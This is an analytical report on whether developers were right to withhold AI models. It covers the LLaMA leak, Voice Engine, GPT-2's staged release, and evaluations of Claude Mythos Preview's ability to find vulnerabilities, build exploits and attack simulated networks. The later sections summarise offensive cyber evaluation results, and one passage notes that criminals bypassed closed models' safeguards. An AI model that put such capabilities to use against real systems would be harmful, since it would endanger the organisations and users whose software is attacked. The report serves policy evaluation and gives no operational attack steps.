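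Staggered access allows a third comparison, between people who already have a model and people still waiting for it. Its assumptions are that the order of access is unrelated to the outcome, that early users don't share the model or its results, and that nobody changes their behaviour in anticipation of access. Choosing the order by lottery would satisfy the first assumption.

This design works better for studying defenders than attackers, because an attacker in one country can hit targets in another, and anyone can download open weights on the day they are released. Anthropic admitted partners to Project Glasswing in more than one round, so a researcher could compare repairs at early partners with those at later ones. But a developer will naturally choose the most important organisations first, and these may repair their software faster even without early access.

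### The LLaMA leak

On 24 February 2023, Meta offered LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, to researchers who requested access and accepted a noncommercial licence. About a week later, someone posted a link to the whole package on the forum 4chan, and users quickly copied it to other sites, which made the restricted models available to everyone. Meta filed takedown requests, according to *Runaway LLaMA*.

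Within days of the leak, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that if reports of malicious misuse remained "conspicuously absent in the next few months", people should rethink the risk of open models. They noted that slightly weaker models had been public for years with no documented malicious use outside a research study. They doubted that cheaper text would help propagandists or spammers much, because producing messages was not the hard part of their work.

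They also considered whether malicious use was happening undetected, and thought it unlikely because people had discovered so many harmless or annoying misuses, such as students cheating on homework. This argument is weaker than it looks, because teachers read homework closely and know who handed it in, while a fraudster tries to stay anonymous and the victim may never suspect that a machine wrote the message.

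In June, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta for the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023), listing fears of spam, fraud, malware, privacy violations and harassment. They complained that LLaMA would write a message in which someone posing as a son asked for money, while ChatGPT refused. Their examples of what had already happened were much milder. People had used LLaMA to write profiles and automate conversations on the dating app Tinder, and Stanford researchers had taken down a LLaMA-based chatbot that gave incorrect and troubling answers.

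The criminal market offers more systematic evidence. Lin and colleagues identified the model behind seven of the commercial services in their 2023 study. Six used OpenAI's closed models, and one used a modified version of Llama 2, the successor to the leaked LLaMA. Their shortlist of frequently abused models did include a role-play chatbot that volunteers had built on the original LLaMA, but criminals mostly chose closed models whose safeguards they could bypass.

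The same study suggests that the help wasn't very good. In a survey with 83 valid responses, participants recognised 78% of the services' phishing emails, compared with 69% of phishing emails from before GPT-3.5. The emails had no sender addresses, so the test covered only the text. The services also wrote 22 working programs to exploit two known vulnerabilities, but none succeeded against the software they targeted. AI might still have made attacks cheaper for criminals, which neither test measured.

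A more alarming case is hard to link to the leak. In *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, Pomfret and Pang (2024) reported that researchers at institutions linked to China's army had built a military chatbot on a Meta model. Pomfret and Pang call the model Llama 2 but give its release date as February 2023, when Meta announced the original Llama. If it was Llama 2, the researchers didn't need a leaked copy, because Meta had published that model openly in July 2023.

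Llama 2 also ended the natural experiment after less than five months, since anyone who wanted a Meta model could then download a newer one legally. The evidence suggests that the leak added little serious misuse in that time. Criminals already had access to more capable closed models, so the marginal risk was probably small. Leaking a model far more capable than any other might do more harm.

### Voice Engine

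In late 2022, OpenAI developed Voice Engine, which can imitate a person's voice from a 15-second recording. It released the model with preset voices in 2023 but withheld the ability to clone new ones. In *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024), OpenAI said that imitating voices carried serious risks, especially in an election year, and urged banks to stop using voices to verify customers. It wanted any wide release to include a list of prominent people whose voices nobody could clone, and checks that other speakers had agreed to the cloning.

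Fortune (2024) reported that several startups were already selling voice cloning, some of them to the public, and that authorities were investigating robocalls that had imitated President Biden before the New Hampshire primary. Those calls came before OpenAI's announcement. A year later, Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* found that four of the six companies failed to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning.

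OpenAI has remained more cautious than its rivals. Salama (2025), in *Updates for developers building with voice*, announced broader access to custom voices, but only for eligible customers. In late October 2026, according to its developer guide, OpenAI still limited voices cloned from recordings to eligible customers and required the speaker to record a set statement of consent. The general public has therefore gone without OpenAI's version for more than two and a half years, while rivals sold theirs.

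Criminals did use cloned voices in the meantime. Americans reported losing more than $5 million in 2025 to distress scams, in which a caller imitates a relative in an emergency, according to PPC Land's account of the FBI figures. That is a small part of the $893 million in reported losses linked to AI, and of the $20.9 billion in total. The true figure is probably higher, because the FBI counted a complaint as AI-related only if the victim mentioned AI. Cloned voices were also used in other crimes, including some of the business email fraud that cost companies more than $30 million, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*.

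Some of this fraud would have happened without voice cloning, since scammers were impersonating relatives long before AI. However, an executive at a fraud-detection company told Axios in *AI voice-cloning scams* (2025) that the pace and believability of the calls had "fundamentally changed". The $5 million therefore does not measure how much harm voice cloning added, let alone how much OpenAI's product would have added.

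People misused rival voice-cloning products much as OpenAI had expected. This confirms OpenAI's fear but weakens the case that withholding Voice Engine prevented much harm, because OpenAI's decision couldn't affect those products. Withholding could still have prevented some fraud if Voice Engine was cheaper or more convincing than its rivals, or if OpenAI's many customers would have brought cloning to people who had never looked for it. Testing Voice Engine against the products on sale in March 2024, with the same recordings and listeners, would help settle how much more convincing it was, if at all.

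## GPT-2, the longest record to judge by

Unlike Voice Engine, GPT-2 is a withheld model that OpenAI eventually published. Some of the people behind the decision to withhold it have since explained or criticised that decision. A reviewer can therefore compare what OpenAI feared with what it learned during the delay, and with what people did once they had the model.

### OpenAI's fears and its reasons for each release

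In February 2019, OpenAI feared that GPT-2 could be used for fake news, impersonation, abusive posts, spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money). Its evidence was mainly samples of the model's writing. Getting a good sample took a few tries, and on familiar subjects such as Brexit the model produced a reasonable one about half the time.

Shevlane's *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, an Oxford doctoral dissertation based on 42 interviews with AI researchers, describes in detail what happened inside OpenAI. A senior employee, whom Shevlane calls Cameron, described staff playing with the model during 2018 and asking others whether to worry about "deep fakes for text". Some told the staff not to release the model before the US midterm elections that November. Around the end of the year, Cameron sat in an airport generating fake news about Brexit and was startled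 by how good the model had become.

OpenAI had other motives besides fear of misuse. Cameron said that withholding the model was also "a symbolic thing", a way to start changing how AI researchers publish before the stakes became high. In January 2019, Google researchers mentioned "generating realistic, long articles" as a possible use of a related model, and Cameron's colleagues wanted to frame the subject before others did. That gave OpenAI a reason to describe the danger vividly, though it is different from wanting to sell a product.

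OpenAI released four versions. It originally gave the sizes of the three smaller ones as 117, 345 and 762 million parameters, so the numbers in older accounts differ from those in later ones.

| Parameters | Public from | Main reasons OpenAI gave |
|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 14 February 2019 | Researchers could experiment with a much weaker model |
| 355 million | May 2019 | Substantially less risk of misuse than the full model, and many others could already train something similar |
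| 774 million | August 2019 | Research with partners, no misuse found so far, and several beneficial uses |
| 1.5 billion | 5 November 2019 | Text only slightly more credible than the previous version's, no strong evidence of misuse, and a wish to complete the test case |

OpenAI first explained how it was making these decisions in its May announcement. The factors included how easily different users could get coherent text from each model size, how much human help the model needed, how soon others would publish an equivalent, and how much demand there was for beneficial uses. OpenAI set no threshold for any of them, so an outsider could not have predicted from the list when OpenAI would release the full model.

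### What the evidence showed about the full model

OpenAI shared the larger versions with outside partners during the delay. Researchers at Cornell University tested whether readers believed the model's articles. In August, OpenAI reported that 72% of one group had judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*. In the same announcement, OpenAI released the 774-million-parameter version and said the research had made it "generally more cautious" about releasing language models.

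By November, the Cornell researchers had credibility scores out of 10 for three sizes of GPT-2: 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the full model. This time OpenAI said the results made it more inclined to release the full model, because it scored so little above the 774-million version.

The two reactions are compatible because OpenAI was making different comparisons. In August, it compared machine-written articles with a newspaper's, and in November it compared the full model with one that anybody could already download, which is the right comparison for marginal risk. But a developer that releases a model in enough small steps can make each one look harmless. The full model scored only 0.19 points above the previous release, but 0.84 points above the 355-million-parameter version.

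The survey had the merit of testing the withheld model itself, but it measured whether readers found an article credible, and a credible article may not change anyone's mind. For the August results, a person generated samples and periodically picked some to show readers, to imitate a real disinformation campaign. If a larger model's main advantage is that the person can discard fewer bad drafts, such a test will miss most of that advantage.

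Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained GPT-2 models further on material from four ideological positions (white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism) and showed that the resulting models could produce synthetic propaganda for each. This established that the misuse was possible, but not how much the full model would add, since OpenAI's summary does not compare the different model sizes with each other or the models' output with what extremists already write themselves.

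Research on detection gave OpenAI more reason to worry about larger models, because their text was harder to detect. OpenAI's detector identified about 95% of the full model's text, but that rate is not much use when humans write most of the text being checked. Suppose machines wrote 100 of the 10,000 comments on a website, and the detector also wrongly flags 5% of human comments. It will flag 95 machine-written comments and 495 human ones, so about five in six of the comments it flags will be human. In August, OpenAI estimated that a working system would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. If the detector in this example classified 99.9% of both kinds of comment correctly, it would flag about 100 machine-written comments and only about 10 human ones.

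OpenAI also watched for misuse. By November, it had seen people discussing GPT-2 as a tool for spam and phishing, but had found no code, instructions or actual cases. A reviewer can learn little from this about the full model, because the 774-million-parameter version had been public for less than three months, and people run open weights on their own computers, where OpenAI could not see what they did. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat.

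### How long OpenAI's lead lasted

An assistant professor at New York University told the press in 2019 that one person with enough computing power could reproduce GPT-2 within a month or two. Others took longer than that to publish an equivalent, partly because some chose to hold back.

In late May, researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI announced Grover, a model similar to GPT-2 but designed to write fake news. They had started the project only in April. Readers rated Grover's propaganda as more trustworthy than propaganda written by humans. The team initially kept the largest version off the internet, but it published the training code and sent the model to researchers who asked by email. The lead author, Rowan Zellers, told Shevlane that he checked requesters by searching their names on Google.

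In June, Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, announced that he had replicated the full GPT-2 and would publish it on 1 July unless somebody convinced him not to. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, he estimated that the project had taken him about 200 hours and €600 to €800, on top of free computing from Google that he later valued at around $43,000.

OpenAI's staff spoke to Leahy within a day or so and told him more about how propagandists might use the model, but he still leaned towards publishing. Buck Shlegeris, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, did not think releasing this model would do much direct harm. But he then argued to Leahy that researchers should get used to giving each other time when one of them was worried, because later systems might be far more dangerous. Leahy agreed and kept his model private.

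The replica was poor. In an *Addendum*, Leahy compared it with GPT-2 using perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. On one standard test, his model scored 109.47 and OpenAI's scored 8.63. Leahy doubted that his model was even as dangerous as the smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI had published in February. His decision to withhold it is therefore evidence about how researchers might cooperate, but it did not keep a dangerous model from anyone.

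Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released the first public equivalent on 22 August. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, in *OpenGPT-2*, put the cost of training at about $50,000 in cloud computing and stressed that the students had no previous experience in language modelling. The students adapted Grover's published code, so the Grover team helped to end the delay while withholding its own largest model. Shevlane read the test results as showing that OpenGPT-2 was generally slightly worse than the full GPT-2 but better than the 774-million-parameter version.

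In September, the software company Salesforce published CTRL, a 1.6-billion-parameter model that let users choose the kind of text they wanted, such as posts in the style of a conspiracy forum. Critics had argued that GPT-2 was too hard to steer to be much use for propaganda, and CTRL addressed that weakness. The Grover team released its largest model the same month. Nvidia had trained a GPT-2 model with 8.3 billion parameters by August, though OpenAI's timeline mentions only the training, not a release.

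OpenAI's lead over the public lasted 27 weeks, if OpenGPT-2 counts as equivalent. Shevlane estimates that four to seven months passed before a malicious actor could have downloaded something similar. OpenAI kept the full model back for almost 11 weeks after OpenGPT-2 appeared, more than a quarter of the whole delay.

OpenAI might have kept its lead longer if it had said less about GPT-2. Leahy told Shevlane that OpenAI had turned the model into "a myth", which made copying it more attractive to someone with a hacker's temperament. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director in 2019, similarly suspects in *Import AI 375* (2024) that fewer people would have replicated the model if OpenAI had simply published it, because they would have been less keen to prove the company wrong. Google made copying easier. All the replications that Shevlane discusses ran on its cloud service, and Gokaslan said that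 Google had a commercial interest in seeing such models trained on its chips.

Withholding GPT-2 could not realistically have kept others from building an equivalent for long. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted by Willison (2026), calculates that OpenAI's original training run cost about $43,000 and that he could beat the result for about $73 in January 2026. He estimates that the cost fell by a factor of roughly 2.5 each year, which would halve it every nine months. Even at the 2019 price, a government or large company could have afforded the training run, so the delay mainly held back individuals and small groups.

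### The argument at the time

Zhang (2019) argued for release in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, distinguishing destructive technologies from deceptive ones. Governments have to restrict access to nuclear weapons because knowing about them does not protect anyone from fallout. But a fake photograph loses much of its power once people know how easily anybody can make one. Stalin could erase his enemies from photographs because few people knew about retouching, whereas Photoshop has been available for decades without ruining society. Zhang concluded that the best defence against GPT-2 was to let as many people as possible see what it could do.

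Zhang also doubted that the model was good enough to be dangerous. In OpenAI's showcase story about a herd of unicorns, the animals have one horn in one sentence and four in the next. Other critics thought the advance was too small to justify the fuss. One researcher joked on Twitter that GPT-2 must be dangerous because it had beaten the previous best perplexity by 0.8 on a test using Wikipedia articles.

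In *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, published in The Gradient, Zelikman (2019) replied that the model was a substantial improvement, especially at keeping track of long passages. It had set the Wikipedia record without being trained specifically for that test, unlike the previous record-holder. On LAMBADA, which requires a model to use the context of a long passage, GPT-2 had cut the best perplexity from 99 to 8.6, while people score about 1 to 2. He mainly feared astroturfing, the use of fake supporters to make a cause look popular. People already did this, but they either paid human writers or reused the same few sentences, which made the fraud easy to spot. GPT-2 could make every fake comment different at almost no cost.

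He thought the comparison with Photoshop failed because people rely on words for nearly everything they tell each other. They can learn to distrust a surprising photograph, but distrusting every written comment would mean giving up online discussion, or at least anonymity. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI education group fast.ai, had warned that such technology could fill the web with plausible prose and "drown out all other speech". Yet the day after OpenAI's announcement, fast.ai published *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), which set out the case for release without claiming to settle the matter.

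Zhang and Zelikman agreed on more than their headlines suggest. Zhang accepted that a short delay might be wise for an especially dangerous deceptive technology, and said that if OpenAI believed GPT-2 was one, it should commit to a release date. Zelikman expected someone to publish an equivalent model within a few months, and admitted that the governments and corporations with the most to gain could build their own. They disagreed mainly about what society could do with a few months. Zhang wanted the public to learn from using the model, while Zelikman wanted lawmakers and researchers to have time to respond before everyone could use it.

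Critics also said that the delay held back defenders. Cohen said in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) that models like GPT-2 were the best tools for identifying their own output, so withholding them slowed research into countermeasures more than it slowed replication. OpenAI had partly answered this in May by publishing text samples from all four sizes of GPT-2, about 250,000 for each combination of model and settings. Researchers could train detectors on these samples without having the full model, but could not use them to study the effects of further training the full model, which OpenAI had found made detection harder.

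### Fake comments on a Medicaid proposal

In late October 2019, a week before OpenAI released the full model, a student named Max Weiss tested Zelikman's fear on a government website. He used GPT-2 to write comments on Idaho's proposal to change Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites* describes how Weiss trained the model further on earlier public comments, then used an automated program to submit 1,001 generated comments over four days. They made up 55.3% of the 1,810 comments the site received. He then told the agency and withdrew them.

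Weiss also recruited 108 people online, trained them on more obvious examples, and then asked them to tell the fake comments from the others. They classified the fake comments correctly 49.63% of the time, about as well as if they had guessed at random.

The experiment confirms that what OpenAI feared was technically possible. But Weiss used the 124-million-parameter version, which OpenAI had released on the day of the original announcement. This smallest model was already good enough for short comments on a single topic, so withholding the full one did not protect the website. The same conclusion doesn't extend to longer articles, because the larger versions were better at staying coherent over many paragraphs.

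Simple programs could flood a government website without even the smallest GPT-2 model. In 2017, the Federal Communications Commission received about 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all content equally. According to Weiss, more than 21 million of them came from programs that swapped words and phrases in a template. Researchers could spot these comments afterwards because they were repetitive. GPT-2 removed the repetition, and Weiss recommended defences that don't depend on spotting it, such as the puzzles websites use to tell people from machines.

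### Whether later misuse counts

Clark wrote in 2024 that all the misuses on OpenAI's list had happened, but mostly with much better systems that appeared much later. He thought the misuses had also been less significant than he and his colleagues had expected. In his view, the most disruptive use of language models was producing low-grade content to make money online, which was not on the list.

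Misuse of these later systems is weak evidence that OpenAI was right to withhold GPT-2. People would probably have misused far more capable systems once they became cheap and easy to use, whether or not GPT-2 was dangerous. The misuse shows that OpenAI was worried about the right kind of harm, but it hardly changes the odds that GPT-2 itself would have caused it.

Mild consequences from stronger models are better evidence. If criminals and propagandists did only limited damage with systems that wrote far better than GPT-2, they would probably have done less with GPT-2. This reasoning assumes that the public and internet platforms had not become much better at defending themselves in the meantime. If they had, GPT-2 might have caused more harm in 2019 than its successors did later.

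The full model's history is the most direct evidence. OpenAI published the model a year before the 2020 US presidential election, so anyone who wanted to use it for political propaganda had plenty of time. Some misuse may have gone undetected, but by Clark's account the feared uses mostly did not appear until better systems existed. That fits a model that was too weak or too awkward for most people to misuse.

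Clark says OpenAI had imagined the wrong attacker. He and his colleagues asked what an "evil OpenAI" would do with the model, but few groups had OpenAI's skills or money. He thinks misuse grew when simple interfaces such as ChatGPT made the technology easy for everyone to use. The same mistake could affect other decisions about withholding a model, because a developer's staff are unusually good at getting results from their own model. Their success in a test may be poor evidence of what an ordinary criminal could do.

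Clark also criticised OpenAI's evidence. The company had studied how people responded to synthetic news, but had no experiment to support its claim about impersonation. His essay alone should not settle the matter, since he was using GPT-2 to argue for humility about AI regulation in general. Still, he had helped write the original announcement, so he was criticising his own judgement.

### Withholding as a rehearsal

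If GPT-2 was never very dangerous, the best remaining defence of withholding it is that OpenAI was practising for later models. Its staff expected those models to need careful release, and thought the AI community should learn how to do it while mistakes would do little harm. Cameron told Shevlane that if researchers did not start changing publication norms when it seemed "like a big joke", they would not be ready when it became important. Zelikman made much the same argument from outside the company, calling GPT-2 "a good toy example".

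OpenAI had begun to give this reason before the model proved harmless. In February 2019, it called its decision an experiment and said that it hoped to provide a case study. In August, Clark told MIT Technology Review that the field would need historical examples of handling high-stakes research, and that if none existed, "you have to generate [your own] evidence". By November, OpenAI acknowledged that others had already released larger models, so it explicitly gave the rehearsal as its reason for finishing the process.

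Some evidence suggests that the rehearsal influenced people. Hugging Face and the Grover team adopted similar staged releases, and the company AI21 Labs published only a 345-million-parameter version of its own text generator. Leahy held back his replica because of an argument about norms. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought that staged release had been of little use for such an easily copied model but might set a precedent for others.

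The cooperation was fragile, though. Neither the Brown students nor Salesforce consulted OpenAI's policy team before publishing. Despite his caution, Leahy tried to build large models himself and co-founded EleutherAI, a research collective. In the Open Source Initiative's *Episode 3*, he said EleutherAI began in 2020, when he read about GPT-3, OpenAI's next model, and suggested to an online chat group that it would be fun to build a similar one.

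OpenAI did not repeat the staged release for GPT-3 either. It kept the weights and let people use the model through an API. Shevlane regards this as a more radical break with normal scientific publishing than GPT-2's staged release. OpenAI may well have learned from GPT-2 that it could not control a model by delaying the release of its weights, which would be a useful lesson, though not the one the rehearsal was meant to provide.

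Another difficulty is that rehearsal can justify withholding any model, even a harmless one. If a developer says that a model is too dangerous to release and it turns out not to be, people may take the next warning less seriously. Clark concluded that those who depart from a norm because of an imagined future should "expect a counterreaction". The risk is smaller when the developer says openly that it is practising, as OpenAI did, but headlines about a model too dangerous to release largely obscured that qualification.

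### How the decision fares on each standard

OpenAI's process was reasonable for a first attempt and improved over the year. Staff tried the model extensively and discussed it among themselves. Before publishing the announcement, they also asked outsiders to comment on it, including researchers in law and AI governance. But they set no conditions for releasing the full model, and didn't begin sharing it with research partners under a stated policy until May.

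OpenAI had good grounds for its stated belief that others would soon catch up, but much weaker evidence that GPT-2 was dangerous. The samples showed that the model could write plausible fake news, but not that anyone would find it more useful than existing methods. OpenAI admitted that it was unsure, so its claim that misuse was possible is easier to defend than the alarm that followed in the press.

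The delay did fairly little harm, because people could use the smaller versions and some researchers had access to the larger ones. One harm was wasted effort. OpenAI knew of more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2 by August, and at $50,000 each they would have spent over $250,000 on computing, though some would have trained such models anyway. If the total cost of the delay, including lost research and products, was $2 million, and the feared misuse would have done $200 million of damage, the delay had to cut the chance of that misuse by one percentage point to break even.

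In February, someone could reasonably have believed that it would. Weiss's experiment suggests otherwise for fake comments, but he ran it in October, so it can't count against the original decision. A reviewer can still ask why OpenAI did not run a similar test on the smallest version before publishing it. The last 11 weeks are harder to defend, because anyone who wanted a comparable model could download OpenGPT-2, which left the rehearsal as almost the only benefit of withholding.

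OpenAI's delay in releasing the full GPT-2 model probably prevented very little misuse, since the model seems to have caused little after its release. The delay didn't do much lasting damage either. Its largest effect may have been on how other developers thought about releasing their own models. Judging that effect means weighing the groups that copied OpenAI's caution against those that published a replica to prove it wrong.

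## Whether Claude Mythos Preview was as dangerous as claimed

OpenAI justified withholding GPT-2 mainly with samples of its writing. Seven years later, Anthropic had much more evidence for withholding Claude Mythos Preview, including previously unknown flaws in real software that the software's makers then fixed. Outsiders still disagreed about the danger, partly because most couldn't use the model and partly because they were arguing about different skills.

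### What Anthropic said in April 2026

On 7 April, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including at least one in every leading operating system and web browser. Anthropic expected similar abilities to spread soon and warned that the consequences for economies, public safety and national security could be severe. It did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, but it hoped to release other models of the same class eventually, once safeguards could block their most dangerous outputs. It intended to try those safeguards on a less dangerous model first.

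Anthropic's security researchers explained the reasoning the same day in a technical post, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). They expected such models to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, as earlier automated bug-finding tools had, but feared that attackers might benefit more at first if developers released the models carelessly. They also reported that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training had asked the model to find a serious flaw overnight and had a working exploit by morning. This suggests that unskilled attackers could benefit too, though Clark's warning about GPT-2 applies, because engineers at an AI company are not typical attackers.

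In its system card, Anthropic attributed the restriction largely to these cyber skills and not to its Responsible Scaling Policy. The card's assessment under that policy covers chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and automated research, and concludes that catastrophic risks remain low. This doesn't contradict the public warning, because the policy uses "catastrophic" only for the most extreme harms, such as threats to human existence. The cyber tests are in a separate section, which doesn't estimate how likely a serious attack was or how much harm it might do. A reviewer would have to estimate both to apply the expected-value test.

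### Three separate skills

The debate often treated three separate skills as one: finding vulnerabilities, building exploits for them, and breaking into a network that people are actively defending.

An attacker doesn't always need all three. When a software maker publishes a fix, it reveals that there was a flaw, and many users don't install the fix at once. Someone who can quickly build an exploit for that flaw can attack those users without having to discover a flaw. But an exploit for one program may not get an attacker very far into a company whose security staff notice the intrusion and stop it.

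### Finding vulnerabilities

Outsiders could not check Anthropic's count of "thousands" of flaws. More than 99% of the flaws were still unfixed, so publishing the details would have helped attackers. Contractors had reviewed 198 of the model's reports by hand and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them. Carlini and colleagues reasoned that if the other reports were similar, thousands more flaws would prove serious. The other reports may differ, because Anthropic sent the ones that looked most severe for review.

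In the AI Now Institute's *Safety first puts Anthropic ahead in game of AI spin*, its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, complained that Anthropic had given no false-positive rates and no comparison with existing automated tools. The security expert Bruce Schneier similarly observed in *Mythos and Cybersecurity* that agreement about the severity of 198 reports doesn't show how often the model flagged sound code. Anthropic had a partial answer for memory-handling flaws, because a standard tool can automatically confirm that such a flaw causes an error. In one widely used video program, Carlini and colleagues had not yet found a false positive of this kind.

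The experiment that sceptics cited most came from AISLE, a company that sells an AI system for finding and fixing vulnerabilities. Its founder, Fort, gave eight mostly small and cheap models the code containing two of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased, and reported the results in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*. All eight recognised a flaw in the operating system FreeBSD, including one that cost 11 cents per million tokens (word fragments). Only one fully explained a subtler flaw in OpenBSD, another operating system, and one more explained part of it. Fort concluded that much of the value lies in the software and expertise that direct a model to the right code, and that Anthropic had overstated how exclusive its model's abilities were.

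Many people took this to mean that cheap models could do what Mythos Preview did. But Fort had picked out the relevant function for the models, often with hints, and described their performance as an upper limit on what they would achieve in a fully autonomous search. After a reader raised the question, Fort also tested six of the models three times each on the corrected FreeBSD code. They wrongly called it vulnerable in 12 of the 18 runs, and only one model was right every time. In a program with 1,000 functions and one flaw, that error rate would produce over 660 false alarms. The rate would probably be lower on ordinary code, which looks less like the flawed version, but people would still have many false alarms to sort through.

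The security company Semgrep tested how much the hints mattered in *Needles and haystacks* (2026). It gave five publicly available models eight attempts each at finding the same two flaws in whole files, and none found either flaw reliably. When Semgrep showed them only the relevant function, they did much better, and the three leading American models recognised the nature of the FreeBSD flaw in every run. Recognising a flaw in code that someone has singled out is therefore much easier than finding it in a whole file.

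Semgrep's test is limited because it did not include Mythos Preview and eight attempts are few. A model that finds a flaw in one attempt out of ten will miss it in all eight about 43% of the time. Anthropic had run Mythos Preview about a thousand times on OpenBSD, for under $20,000, and found several dozen other problems along with the showcased flaw. Older models might also have found more with that many attempts. Vidoc Security's *We reproduced Anthropic's Mythos findings with public models* describes reproducing at least part of Anthropic's showcase with two older models and a procedure that divided the code into chunks.

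Some commentators made the evidence against Anthropic look broader than it was. Newport's *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?* listed Fort's experiment and a summary of it by Hugging Face's chief executive as separate findings, as a reader pointed out. Schneier also relied on AISLE's work and apparently advises the company, according to the forum post *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*. AISLE and Anthropic had products to sell, so a reviewer should look for comparisons that neither company controlled.

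In June, the research organisation Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It reported that after 21 organisations began using the model, their disclosures of serious vulnerabilities rose to 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But they were also searching much harder, since Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use through Project Glasswing. Older models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money, so Epoch AI could not tell how much of the rise was due to the new model's skill.

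The results for curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, were much less impressive. Mythos Preview found one low-severity vulnerability and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found problems to a "more advanced degree" than earlier tools. Epoch AI took this as a sign that AI was already very good at finding vulnerabilities. However, several AI tools had searched curl before, and even a much better model can't find flaws that have already been fixed.

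In Anthropic's own tests, Carlini and colleagues ran each model once from about 7,000 starting points in open-source software. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes at the two lowest levels of severity, while Claude Opus 4.6, the previous best model, caused no more than about 275. This suggests that Mythos Preview found more flaws per attempt, though not necessarily per dollar. Its advantage may also depend on the type of flaw. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here's how they compare to Mythos* tested for one type of website flaw and ranked a Mythos model 15th out of 17 set-ups by the share of known flaws found. Semgrep cautioned that it had scored Mythos differently and that Mythos had also been looking for many other kinds of flaw.

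### Building exploits

Anthropic was more worried about what the model could do with a vulnerability once it had one. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, May 2026) says that what "concerned us most" was the model's ability to turn flaws into the components of an attack and combine them into a complete one. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company that tested the model as a partner, similarly found that earlier models would describe an interesting bug and stop, while Mythos Preview could join several minor bugs into one serious exploit.

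These are the main comparisons with Opus 4.6:

| Test | Task | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox 147 | Build exploits from known flaws, with some of the browser's defences removed | 181 working exploits | 2, in several hundred attempts |
| ExploitBench | Take full control of a browser component, with its standard defences on, using 41 known flaws | Succeeded with 21 | Succeeded with none |
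| ExploitGym | Run forbidden code using 898 known flaws, with defences off and a two-hour limit | Succeeded with 157 | Succeeded with 15 |

Only the Firefox result was available when Anthropic announced its decision. The AI critic Gary Marcus dismissed it as a proof of concept because the test had removed important defences. In *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*, he also argued that open models could do a fair amount of the same work and that the new model was only incrementally better. His criticism of the test was fair, since Anthropic itself reported that the test left out the browser's sandbox, a barrier meant to contain an attack, and that nearly every success used the same two flaws. But both models faced the same kind of task, so the missing defences alone can't explain a difference as large as 181 to 2.

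ExploitBench later answered part of Marcus's objection, because it kept the standard defences on. Academic researchers designed the test, Anthropic ran its own models on it, and the researchers verified the results. Full control in this test roughly means taking over one browser tab, not the whole computer, so it is still not a complete attack.

Newport called the progress incremental for a different reason. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known vulnerabilities, Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and Opus 4.6 scored 66.6%. But this test is weak evidence of how well a model can build exploits. Epoch AI also estimates that about 5% of the tasks are too vaguely described to solve, which would make the highest achievable score about 95%. Mythos Preview would then have reduced the gap to that score from about 28 points to 12.

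Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber tests, most of which measure exploit building, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. This lead is over the trend and doesn't mean that rivals needed seven months to catch up. According to Epoch AI, some people had found the model no better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 because they used results from an early version of Mythos Preview or from tests that both models had nearly mastered.

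AISLE's experiments do not contradict any of this. Fort asked models to reason about exploits but never had them build one, and suggested that Mythos Preview might be unusually good at building them. AISLE later claimed to match Mythos at finding unknown vulnerabilities, but expressly did not claim to match it at writing exploits. Fort argued that exploit building matters less to defenders, who mostly need to find and fix flaws. That is a good reason for a defender to use cheaper models, but Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview because of what attackers might do with it.

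### Attacking a network

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos Preview on both isolated skills and complete attacks. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, which require a model to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model could complete any challenge at that level before April 2025.

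For a more realistic test, AISI built a simulated company network that an attacker could take over in 32 steps, which it estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It failed on a second network that simulated industrial equipment, though it got stuck in the office systems before reaching the industrial ones.

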